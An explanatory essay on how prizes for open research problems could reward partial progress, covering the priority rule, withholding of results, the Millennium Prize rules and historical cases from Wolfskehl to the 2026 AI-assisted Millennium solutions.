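# Rewarding Partial Progress in Prizes for Open Research Problems

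## How prizes for open problems work and what counts as partial progress

A prize for an open research problem is money that a sponsor promises to whoever answers a question that nobody has yet answered. It is an inducement prize, meaning that the sponsor states the goal first and pays later if someone reaches it. In 1714 the British government offered one for a way to measure longitude. In 1908 the academy of sciences in Göttingen announced the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles collected the money in 1997.

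Prizes for open problems are usually winner-takes-all, with the whole purse going to the first or best complete solution. Yet a solver normally builds on other people's work, such as an easy case settled years before or a technique from a failed attempt. A step prize pays for such contributions while the main problem is still open. Whether step prizes help depends on what researchers do with a useful finding, which depends partly on what they stand to lose.

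### Who bears the risk of failure

A research grant puts the risk on the funder. Azoulay and Li (2022) explain in *Scientific Grant Funding* that the funder pays before anyone can guarantee a result and cannot ask for the money back if the project fails. Grants suit work whose goal nobody can specify beforehand. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) give the Wolfskehl Prize as an example of the opposite case, where it was roughly clear from the start what success would mean.

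Researchers competing for an inducement prize invest their own time and capital, and they lose both if they fail or if a rival finishes first. Teams competing for the Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for private spaceflight, spent over $100 million in total, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a guide from Challenge Works, a British organisation that runs such contests. Theoretical work needs far less equipment, but somebody still has to pay the researcher's salary. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature, reports the argument that academics may be able to pursue a prize only when the work complements research that other sources already fund, or when they can find partners in industry.

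A retroactive prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done, with no goal announced beforehand. Williams notes that economists call these "blue-sky" prizes, and call prizes with a goal fixed in advance "targeted". Researchers again bear the risk of failure, plus the risk that no committee notices their work. The sponsor can examine the work before paying for it, but has less power to steer researchers towards a particular question. A sponsor of step prizes can either list the steps it wants in advance or look back over a year's work and pay for whatever turned out to help.

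### The priority rule

Researchers also compete for credit, and did so long before anyone offered them prize money. Under the priority rule, the scientific community credits a result to whoever first makes it public. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, stresses that whoever comes second gets no credit, however narrow the gap. He quotes the French scientist François Arago's remark that priority may depend "on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes".

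In practice, scientists who lose a race to publish still get some credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In each race, separate teams had finished the same structure before a rival's version became public. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, which gave them 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The 822 scientists in the field whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a 59 percent penalty. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent in the records. Researchers may therefore be more secretive than their losses justify.

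It is unclear how far these figures apply to mathematics or other theory. A second protein structure is somewhat useful as a check on the first, and Hill and Stein suggest that a late paper may therefore get more attention than it would in pure mathematics. Coming second for a prize is worse than publishing late, because the runner-up gets no money unless the sponsor's rules provide for a share.

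The priority rule rewards announcing a result, since an unpublished proof earns no credit, but it does not always reward announcing it early. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that competing research programmes would reach their common goal sooner if they shared more, but that the priority rule gives each of them a strong reason not to. On his account, a scientist does best to keep data, techniques and half-formed hypotheses secret until making the discovery, and then to publish everything as soon as possible.

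*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) opens with the invention of the laser, which shows both sides of this. In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out on paper how a laser could function but had not built one. They published the theory and applied for a patent. This protected their credit for the idea. When Gordon Gould filed a similar application in March 1959, the patent office refused it because theirs had come first. But their paper also set off a race among American laboratories and gave competitors crucial help. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960. Boyer thinks science as a whole gained from the early publication, since everyone knew the theory sooner and the device arrived faster. He says it is hard to tell whether Schawlow and Townes gained.

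### Kinds of partial result

A partial result advances a problem without solving it. There are several kinds, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. Suppose a warehouse machine can rearrange a row of n parcels using a few fixed types of move, and a sponsor offers $100,000 for a proof that 2n moves are always enough to sort the row by weight.

| Kind of partial result | Example in the parcel problem |
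|---|---|
| Special case | A proof that 2n moves are enough when the parcels come in only two weights |
| Weaker bound | A proof that 5n moves are always enough |
| Reduction to another problem | A proof that the claim follows from an unproved conjecture about shortest paths in networks |
| Counterexample to an approach | A row of nine parcels that takes 25 moves if the machine always places the heaviest remaining parcel next |
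| New method | A measure of disorder that some available move always lowers |
| Data or tool | A program that finds the fewest moves for every row of up to 12 parcels |
| Sharper problem statement | An exact version of the claim that says whether the operator knows all the weights before the first move |

The counterexample rules out one way of proving the claim, which can save other people months of work. It doesn't disprove the claim, because a cleverer sequence of moves might still sort those nine parcels within the 18-move limit.

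Some of these findings are easy to compare. A proof that 4n moves are enough is better than a proof for 5n, and a sponsor could pay a set amount for each decrease in the multiplier. But there is no obvious way to compare a 4n bound with the reduction to networks, which would complete the solution if someone proved the network conjecture but would be worth very little if someone refuted it. Contests in applied computing often avoid this difficulty. The Netflix Prize of 2006, which offered $1 million for better film recommendations and drew over 2,000 teams, measured both intermediate and final progress by the error of a team's predictions. Azoulay and Li point out that in many other fields a funder could not commit to a single metric.

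Boyer uses a narrower concept, the intermediate result, which must be substantial enough for a journal to accept. Its author must already intend to pursue a further result and expect the first to help greatly in reaching it, and it must in fact do so. By this definition, special relativity was not an intermediate result on the way to general relativity, because Einstein thought the theory complete in 1905 and saw the need for a new theory of gravitation only in 1907. The author's expectations matter to a prize designer because someone who finds the new measure of disorder has a motive to hide it if they can see how it might lead to the full proof, but not if they see no further use for it.

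Boyer observes that if a new journal accepted half-steps, researchers competing for credit would do well to publish those too. Results can't usefully be divided into ever smaller pieces, because each extra paper takes work to write, review and later find. A step prize has the same limit, since someone must read every claim.

### Why sharing conflicts with winning

Suppose one team has proved the 5n bound, and nine other teams that need it are each three months away from finding it. If the first team posts its proof, it saves the others a total of 27 months of work, and all ten can start trying to reduce the 5 to 2. The first team gets some academic credit for the bound but gives up its lead. If the only money on offer is the $100,000 for the full proof, publishing lowers the team's chance of winning it and earns the team no money. Keeping a partial result private in order to reach the next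 one first is called withholding.

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes the same conflict. A researcher who shares a breakthrough speeds up the whole field, but it is often in the researcher's own interest to keep quiet. An inducement prize can make this conflict worse. Challenge Works warns that racing teams may duplicate one another's work and hide their intermediate findings, so much that their combined spending exceeds the value of the solution. Williams cites several authors who think that prizes may lead researchers back to secrecy where grants would have encouraged them to publish. She also notes the argument that parallel work can be useful when nobody knows which lead is right. For example, it may be sensible for nine teams to try nine different measures of disorder. But if they all prove a bound that a tenth team has already proved and not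 shared, they add little beyond whatever confidence a second proof gives.

Strevens and Heesen disagree about how far scientists' self-interest conflicts with sharing. Strevens describes a prisoner's dilemma: every scientist would be better off if everyone shared, but each does better by holding back, so the community needs something like a social contract to enforce sharing. Heesen replies that large discoveries often break up into smaller ones that researchers can publish as they go. Each publication earns credit at once, and in many situations that credit outweighs the lead lost by sharing, so even a selfish scientist should share. His argument depends on the small discoveries earning enough, which a prize sponsor can affect by attaching money to them.

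However, more sharing does not always bring a solution sooner. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) point out in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that the rules on sharing affect whether researchers choose to enter a race at all. When researchers can publish partial results, some may take credit for the easy stages and then drop out, even though they would have stayed to the end if only the complete solution counted. In the parcel problem, a generous payment for the two-weight case could attract people who don't intend to work on the general one.

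### Sharing a method, a score or the fact of success

A team that shares its method posts the proof that 5n moves are enough, and rivals can build on it the same day. A team can instead share only its score, by having a referee confirm that it has reached 5n without publishing the proof. Rivals then know that 5n is possible and that they have to beat it, but they still have to work out for themselves how to reach it. Contests often publish scores on a leaderboard, a public ranking that need not reveal anyone's method.

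A team can reveal even less by announcing only that it has settled the two-weight case. Rivals who believe the announcement can stop looking for a counterexample there. It may also discourage them from competing. Bergstrom and colleagues mention research on patent races in which firms release partial information to signal their strength or to induce cautious competitors to quit. An announcement without a proof is hard to check, so a prize that paid for such announcements would invite bluffing.

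Prize rules can set when contestants' methods are disclosed as well as what is disclosed. Under intermediate disclosure, rivals can see the methods during the contest, while under final disclosure they can see them only when it ends. The Protein Data Bank uses a compromise. Scientists deposit a finished structure, usually when they have just submitted a paper, and the archive records the date but withholds the data from competitors until release, typically two to six months later. A prize sponsor could use the same approach to establish who was first without forcing anyone to reveal a method as soon as they found it.

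### The choices a designer has to make

The sponsor of the parcel prize must first decide what to pay for. It can name the steps in advance, such as the 5n bound and the two-weight case, or let a judge reward whatever proves useful. Naming steps in advance requires foresight that sponsors often lack. Azoulay and Li warn that in exploratory research, narrowing the question to make it easier to specify can stifle better solutions.

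According to Williams, a prize that is too small may attract no research, and one that is too large makes the sponsor overpay. With step prizes, the ratio between payments also matters, because Boyer shows that researchers can gain by withholding an early result when the final one earns much more.

The sponsor must also say what a claimant has to publish, and when. If it pays $5,000 for the 5n bound but lets the team keep the proof secret, nobody else can use that progress. If it requires immediate publication, the $5,000 has to compensate the team for giving up its lead.

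Finally, someone has to check the claims. A prize for a complete solution may need this only once, and the Wolfskehl Prize's judges could wait until mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof and a journal had published it. Step prizes need a decision on every step, and a quick one if rivals are already building on the result. Challenge Works notes that rewarding the best entry by a deadline takes more complex judging than rewarding the first to reach a fixed target, and that sponsors who keep changing the rules midway risk losing contestants' trust. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can establish that the 5n bound is correct, but the sponsor would still need people to judge what a new measure of disorder is worth.

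## Prizes that pay only for a complete solution

The Millennium Prizes are the best-known prizes that pay only for complete solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in May 2000 and set aside $1 million for each of seven problems. Until the autumn of 2026, only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved. That autumn, people working with AI systems solved two more and settled part of another. The institute now has to apply rules that it last revised in 2018.

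### What the Millennium rules pay for

Clause 5a of the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* limits eligibility to complete solutions of a problem as its official description defines it. The institute alone decides what counts as complete. Clause 5d also excludes papers that answer a closely related question instead of the official one. If the sponsor of the parcel prize adopted these two clauses, it would pay nothing for the 5n bound or the two-weight case, no matter how much they helped the eventual solver.

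A refutation can be a complete solution too. Two of the seven problems are open questions with no favoured answer, and clause 5b lets a resolution in either direction compete for the prize. These are P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for the motion of fluids. For the other five, clause 5c says that the institute may pay the full prize if a counterexample effectively settles the problem. If the conjecture survives once mathematicians reword it or exclude a special case, the counterexample may earn only a small award.

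The small award is for discoveries such as finding that 2n moves can fail when two parcels weigh exactly the same, while the claim still looks true for parcels of different weights. The institute sets the amount afterwards and takes it from other funds, so the $1 million stays available for the reworded problem. The rules provide no other money for a partial result while a problem is still open.

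Authors must publish a solution in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves after experts advise that the solution is probably correct. They cannot submit it to the institute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute judges acceptance by signs such as articles and conferences about the work and the awards it receives. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.

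Clause 8a lets the institute pay nobody, pay one person, or divide the money among several solvers or their heirs. In clause 8b, the institute promises to "pay special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody published earlier. It may mention that work in the prize citation and may also include its author in the award, even though the author did not finish the problem.

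A partial result can therefore earn a share of the $1 million, but only if someone later completes the solution, a journal publishes that solution, and mathematicians accept it. The institute must also consider the earlier insight crucial and choose to reward it with money as well as a mention. The rules set no minimum share. The institute's decisions are final, and it keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its boards agree to release them. These rules make it hard for a researcher deciding whether to publish a partial result to estimate what clause 8b is worth.

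### The Wolfskehl Prize

Many of these terms resemble those of the Wolfskehl Prize for Fermat's Last Theorem. Paul Wolfskehl, a German physician who had also studied mathematics, left the money in his will, and the academy in Göttingen published the prize's conditions on 27 June 1908.

| | Wolfskehl Prize (1908) | Millennium Prizes (2018 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Purse | 100,000 marks | $1 million for each problem |
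| Publication | In a periodical or as a printed work on sale in bookshops | In a refereed journal, unless the institute relaxes the conditions |
| Wait after publication | At least two years | At least two years |
| Several contributors | The academy may divide the money as it sees fit | The institute may divide the money and may include authors of crucial earlier work |
| Refutation | No payment | The full prize or a small award, depending on what remains of the problem |
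| Deadline | 13 September 2007 | None |

The academy's conditions ruled out manuscripts, but people sent them anyway, and it registered 621 attempted solutions in the first year. Edmund Landau, a mathematician at Göttingen, gave the manuscripts to his students with cards he had printed, which had blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. Paying only for a complete proof had not kept the academy's workload down, because amateurs who sent in a faulty proof usually believed it was complete. The Clay Mathematics Institute protects itself better by requiring a journal's referees to read a proof first. It also promises only to follow what mathematicians are discussing, on the grounds that they could hardly miss a plausible solution to one of its problems.

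Andrew Wiles published his proof in May 1995 and received the prize on 27 June 1997. Inflation and currency reforms had reduced it to about 75,000 German marks, or roughly $50,000. His proof relied on work by Kenneth Ribet, who proved in 1986 that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from part of a conjecture about elliptic curves (curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation). Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem, and Richard Taylor helped him repair a gap that a referee's questions had exposed. The academy could have divided the money but gave it all to Wiles.

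Wiles also went to great lengths to protect his lead. When he heard of Ribet's result, he began working on the conjecture in secret, and he continued for about seven years before announcing a proof in June 1993. After the gap came to light, he declined to release the manuscript while he tried to close it, even though other experts might have helped. The Wolfskehl money was not to blame for this secrecy, since the purse was small by then and the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was enormous. But an all-or-nothing prize rewards secrecy just as the priority rule did here, and a larger purse would have given him another reason for it.

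### Hamilton and Perelman

The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize, and the winner refused it, partly because of how the institute had treated an earlier contributor.

The Poincaré conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the space. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that changes the shape of a space over time, evening out its curvature much as heat evens out the temperature of a metal bar. He proved that if the space begins with a certain kind of positive curvature, the flow makes it round. This settled a special case of the conjecture and suggested a way to prove the rest.

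In a general space, the flow can pinch a thin neck until the curvature there becomes infinite and the equation breaks down. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow just before that moment, cutting out the neck, capping the ends and starting again. He developed this programme over two decades, publishing as he went, but he could not rule out certain kinds of breakdown that the cutting would not fix.

Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, discovered quantities that change in only one direction as the space evolves, and used them to exclude the breakdowns that had stopped Hamilton. He then showed how to carry out the cutting and restarting. Perelman posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Several teams of mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and the institute announced in March 2010 that it would give him the prize.

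Perelman turned down the prize that summer. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected to the decision not to include Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own success. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own, and that he thought the organised mathematical community's decisions were unjust.

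The rules in force in 2010 already allowed the institute to share the prize with the author of crucial earlier work. Hamilton was an exceptionally strong candidate, since he had invented the central method, used it to prove a special case and publicly outlined the rest of the argument. The institute gave him none of the $1 million, though it had given him a Clay Research Award, a separate prize for recent breakthroughs, in 2003. Perhaps it thought that Perelman's new ideas were the decisive ones, or that the 2003 award was the right way to honour Hamilton.

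### Does clause 8b encourage early publication?

Hamilton's case cannot show how clause 8b affects researchers' behaviour, because he had been publishing on the Ricci flow for 18 years before the prize existed.

Suppose a team has found a method that could lead to a solution. Let *w* be its chance of winning the prize if it keeps the method private, and *d* its smaller chance if it publishes. Let *c* be the chance that somebody else completes a solution that depends on the published method, *r* the chance that the institute then includes the team in the award, and *a* the fraction of the purse it would receive. If the team cares only about the prize money, publishing is better when

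*d* + *c* × *r* × *a* > *w*.

Suppose *w* is 30 percent, *d* is 15 percent and *c* is 60 percent. Keeping the method private is then worth $300,000 on average. If the team would receive half the purse as an earlier contributor, publishing is worth $150,000 plus *r* times $300,000, so the team should publish only if it thinks the institute is more likely than not to include it. If its share would be a quarter, publishing is worth $150,000 plus *r* times $150,000, which matches the value of keeping the method private only if inclusion is certain. The institute has had to make this decision only once, and it left the earlier contributor out.

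These numbers are invented, and they leave out the academic credit the team would get immediately for publishing, which Heesen thinks is often enough to make sharing worthwhile. They also ignore the delay before a payment under clause 8b, which can come no sooner than two years after someone finishes the problem. In Hamilton's case, the award came 28 years after the first paper on the Ricci flow.

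The clause gives researchers some reason to publish. It covers only published insights, so a team that is hiding its method when a rival publishes a full solution cannot claim a share. The rules require the solution to appear in a refereed journal but do not require this of the earlier work, so a paper posted online might be enough. The clause is most attractive to people who do not expect to solve the problem, for whom *w* and *d* are both close to zero, but they have little to gain from secrecy anyway. A team that thinks it is close to a solution has the strongest motive to withhold its work, and a vague chance of a share is unlikely to change its mind.

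### The Navier-Stokes solution

In 2026 a second case arose for the institute that seems to fit clause 8b well. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids with internal friction, such as water. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

On 8 September the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another AI model then translated the proof into Lean, a programming language for formal verification. The flow in the proof is subject to a smooth outside force. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the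 official problem description allows this version, so the force does not make the solution incomplete.

The agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already published. The strategy is to add together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the sum has a singularity. By 2023 the two had used it on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. However, their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to get a singularity from a smooth force, as the Millennium problem requires. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

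Because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa shared their strategy early, others could build on it and finished the problem within a few years, but the pair lost the chance to finish it themselves. Martínez-Zoroa said that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", though he was happy for one of the mathematicians who had built on the work. There is no sign that they published in the hope of a share in the prize, and academics have plenty of other reasons to publish. If the institute includes them in an award, future teams can use that precedent to estimate *r*.

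A second group, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used several AI models to prove that the Euler equations can form a singularity under a smooth force. They had a computer-checked proof by 22 August but planned to write a more elegant version before releasing it. In the meantime, OpenAI heard of their progress, and the two mathematicians rushed out their papers about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of the papers.

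OpenAI has acknowledged that it began its own effort because of a rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem, which was not quite true. The rumour drew in a rival with far more computing power instead of discouraging it. OpenAI concedes priority for the Euler result to Buckmaster and Alpöge. This gives them credit but no claim to the $1 million as solvers, because clause 5d excludes closely related questions, and the Euler equations are one. They would also have little claim under clause 8b unless OpenAI's proof depended on something they had published, and they published only 12 hours earlier.

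The prize money seems to have had little influence on this race. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost of the proof at several million dollars, and Daily Baltic puts it at $10 million or more. Both figures exceed the prize, which OpenAI has said it will not seek.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the Yang-Mills problem

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library independently confirmed it the next day.

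This solution is complete and correct, but it does not yet meet the institute's other conditions. Journal referees could not read 17 million lines, so the institute may have to relax its publication conditions, which it can do if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. Even if an approved outlet published the proof on 1 January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029 without changing its rules.

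General acceptance may take longer. Computer checking leaves little doubt that the proof is right, but mathematicians also want to know why it works. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that they had so far learned little from the Navier-Stokes proof, which is tiny compared with the Riemann proof. Somebody will have to turn the Riemann code into an argument that people can follow. That work could decide whether the institute ever pays the prize, but it earns nothing under clause 8b, which covers only insights that came before the solution. The teams who wrote out Perelman's proof were in the same position.

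The Yang-Mills problem shows most plainly what kind of progress an all-or-nothing rule fails to reward. Physicists use Yang-Mills theories to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had constructed one in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) with full mathematical rigour. To solve the Millennium problem, someone has to construct such a theory and then prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

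In October OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction that would settle the first part. A group led by the physicist David Gross examined it and reported in November that the theory satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard list of conditions for this kind of quantum theory. The mass gap remains open, so MathWorld and the institute both list the problem as unsolved.

The construction earns nothing under clause 5a, although it is one of the two things the problem requires. If someone else proves that this theory has a mass gap, the institute could include OpenAI in the award or leave it out, as it did Hamilton. If someone proves a gap for a different construction that does not draw on OpenAI's, clause 8b would not apply. A team that needed the money would have had good reason to keep the construction private and work on the gap. OpenAI's decision to publish is little evidence of what such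 a team would do, because the company can afford to forgo $1 million and has said of the Navier-Stokes result that it wants recognition for its models.

### Who would receive the money

The institute has avoided naming a winner for either of the two complete solutions. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026), it welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and said it would evaluate the work and assign credit under its rules. It called the process "deliberately unhurried".

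In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and acknowledged that it had written the rules when computer checking of proofs was far less developed. But it defended the principles behind the rules, which it said concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". So a computer-checked proof probably won't win the prize until people understand it. The update does not explain how the institute would divide credit between a person, an AI model and the company that owns the model.

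Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said more directly in a BBC interview that week that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The two solutions raise different difficulties. Alpöge is a single, named person, and Daily Baltic reports that he said he proposed the initial strategy during about six weeks of collaboration with Claude. The institute could treat him as the solver and Claude as a very powerful tool he used. The Navier-Stokes paper has no individual author. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject.

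The whole prize could go to the people who did the earlier work. A mathematical blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted clause 8b and imagined Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa receiving the money because the institute could not give it to an AI. This would stretch the wording, since the clause is about including earlier authors in an award and appears to assume that a solver is also receiving one. But the institute can interpret or change its rules as it likes, so it could do this anyway. That would be odd for an all-or-nothing prize, because it would pay only people who had not completely solved the problem.

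### Why a sponsor might still pay only at the end

A complete solution is a clear target. Everybody who works on the Riemann hypothesis knows what a proof must establish, and the sponsor does not have to decide whether a new estimate is worth $20,000 or $50,000. The institute has needed to judge only one solution in detail since 2000. If it had also promised money for progress, it would have had to assess a quarter of a century of papers on seven subjects, and its decisions would have disappointed many more people. Göttingen received 621 attempts in one year, so a sponsor that paid for small advances might receive a very large number of claims.

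It is also easier to recognise an important step after someone has solved the whole problem. Before 2026, most mathematicians looking for singularities in fluids used computer simulations and then bounded the errors. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked with pen and paper, which was unusual in their field. A committee rewarding progress in 2023 might well have favoured the more popular approach. Waiting to pay also keeps the full reward for people willing to attempt the hardest part, which guards against the early exits that Bergstrom and colleagues warn of.

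The institute's stated aims fit this approach. It wanted to show the public that mathematics still has great unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise achievements of historic magnitude. None of these aims requires a quick solution, and the institute can still honour progress through the Clay Research Award, as it did with Hamilton. According to its September statement, some of the breakthroughs leading up to the Navier-Stokes solution had received that award. The approach is less suited to a sponsor that urgently needs an answer, because every month that a useful method stays private may delay the result.

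For such a sponsor, the main objection to all-or-nothing rules is that they penalize a researcher who is close to a solution for sharing progress. They also don't prevent disputes over credit. The dispute over Hamilton's contribution came at the end, when the sponsor had $1 million to give and no agreed way to divide it. Waiting until the end to judge the earlier steps has real advantages, but the sponsor can still set some rules in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute could have promised a fixed part of each prize to researchers who had published crucial work, and still have waited for a complete solution before deciding who they were.

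## Defining a step: fixed thresholds, a judge's discretion and Erdős's prizes

A sponsor who sets aside money for earlier contributors still has to decide whose work counts. One way is to tie payments to a measured quantity, as the British Parliament did for longitude in 1714. Another is to let judges look back and reward whatever work helped. Ernst Kummer and Henri Poincaré both won nineteenth-century prizes this way, for problems they had not solved. A third way, used by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, is to pose hundreds of separate questions and offer prize money for many of them.

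### The Longitude Act

Sailors find their longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that is two minutes wrong gives a longitude half a degree out. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's transcription of the rewards in the 1714 Act, Parliament promised £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree (60 geographical miles), £15,000 for two-thirds of that distance and £20,000 for half of it.

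Half of any reward was due when the commissioners in charge agreed that the method kept ships safe near the shore, and the other half when a ship had used it to reach the West Indies within the stated limit. The commissioners could also spend up to £2,000 on experiments. The Act set a fixed scale of rewards for methods that met its limits, and let the commissioners decide on smaller rewards for methods that missed them but were still of considerable use.

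John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, depended for decades on the discretionary money. The commissioners granted him £500 in 1737, after his first sea clock did well on a voyage to Lisbon, and they kept paying while he built two more large clocks that never competed for the reward. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, lost about five seconds in 81 days on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, which was easily good enough for the £20,000. But the commissioners objected that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to confirm the result, and that a single success might be luck. They gave him £1,500 and asked for another trial.

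On the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was 39 seconds out, an error of less than 10 geographical miles. The commissioners accepted the figure but recommended paying half the reward once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once other people could make copies. Parliament made this law in 1765. Harrison felt that they had changed the terms after he had met them. The commissioners had an argument too. The 1714 Act called for a solution that was "practicable and useful at sea", as Cambridge Digital Library notes, and the watch was not yet much use to a navy because only Harrison, who was in his seventies, could make it.

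Harrison explained the watch to a committee that summer and received the first half of the reward. He argued about the second half for eight years, until George III took his side and Parliament voted him £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. He received about £23,000 in all, more than the top reward, but the commissioners never formally awarded him the top reward itself. In 1774 Parliament replaced the earlier Acts, halved the top reward and demanded harder trials.

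The scale settled how accurate the watch had to be. Harrison and the commissioners fought over matters for which nobody had set a threshold in 1714, such as how many trials were enough and whether anyone else had to be able to build the watch. The scale also didn't help in valuing contributions to the rival method, which used the position of the moon. In 1765 Parliament gave £3,000 to the widow of Tobias Mayer, an astronomer who had compiled good lunar tables, and £300 to Leonhard Euler for mathematics that Mayer had relied on. Euler's equations had no accuracy in miles, so somebody had to judge what they were worth.

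### Thresholds in mathematics

Some problems in pure mathematics have a natural scale as well. In 1946 Erdős asked how few different distances there can be among *n* points in a plane. A square grid has only about *n*/√(log *n*), and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has far fewer. Over the following decades, mathematicians proved that there are always at least about *n* to some power, and they kept raising the power. By 2004 it had reached 0.8641. In 2010 Larry Guth and Nets Katz raised it to 1 by proving that there are always at least a constant times *n*/log *n* distances.

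A sponsor could have paid a fixed sum for every hundredth added to the exponent. Such a scheme would have been easy to run, but it would have paid nothing for one of the most useful steps, György Elekes and Micha Sharir's restatement of the question as one about lines in three-dimensional space. The restatement did not raise the exponent by itself, but Guth and Katz built their proof on it.

The scheme would also have treated the problem as finished in 2010, because the exponent cannot go above 1, even though the exact conjecture was still unproved. For 10¹⁰⁰ points, ignoring the constants in the formulas, the bound with exponent 0.8641 is below the conjectured value by a factor of about 2.6 trillion, while the Guth–Katz bound is below it by a factor of about 15. Whether closing that last gap deserves any money depends on why the sponsor wanted the answer.

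### Kummer's award

The Paris Academy of Sciences set Fermat's Last Theorem as a prize question in 1816 and again in 1850, when it offered 3,000 francs. Nobody proved the theorem, and in 1857 the academy gave the prize to Kummer, a German mathematician who had not entered.

A natural way to attack xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ is to factor the left-hand side using complex numbers whose nth power is 1. The argument works if every number in this larger system factors into primes in only one way, as 12 does into 2 × 2 × 3. Gabriel Lamé announced a proof along these lines to the academy in March 1847, but Kummer had already shown that unique factorisation can fail. Kummer invented extra factors, which he called ideal numbers, to restore it, and used them to prove the theorem for a large class of exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

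This work proved a special case and introduced a new method, and the method turned out to matter more. Algebraists still use a later form of it for questions unrelated to Fermat's Last Theorem. The academy could see some of the method's value by 1857 because the main results were already ten years old. A committee that could only reward proofs for a fixed list of exponents would have paid for the special case alone.

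But the award can hardly have encouraged the work, since Kummer was mainly interested in a different part of number theory and had no reason to expect money for an unfinished proof. If a sponsor wants retrospective awards to change what people do, it has to promise them beforehand and give them often enough that a researcher with a partial proof believes the promise.

### King Oscar's prize and Poincaré's mistake

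A contest held in the name of Oscar II, King of Sweden and Norway, made such a promise. The Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler organised the contest and announced it in 1885, with a gold medal and 2,500 crowns for the winner. Entrants could choose among four problems. The first was to find an infinite series that gives the positions, at all times, of any number of bodies attracting one another under Newton's law of gravity. If nobody managed this, the announcement allowed the judges to reward a complete solution to some other problem in mechanics.

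Poincaré entered a long memoir about the motion of three bodies, one of them too light to affect the other two. Mittag-Leffler judged the entries with Charles Hermite and Karl Weierstrass, two of the leading mathematicians in Europe. They agreed that Poincaré had not answered the question, but in January 1889 they gave him the prize because his methods were new and powerful.

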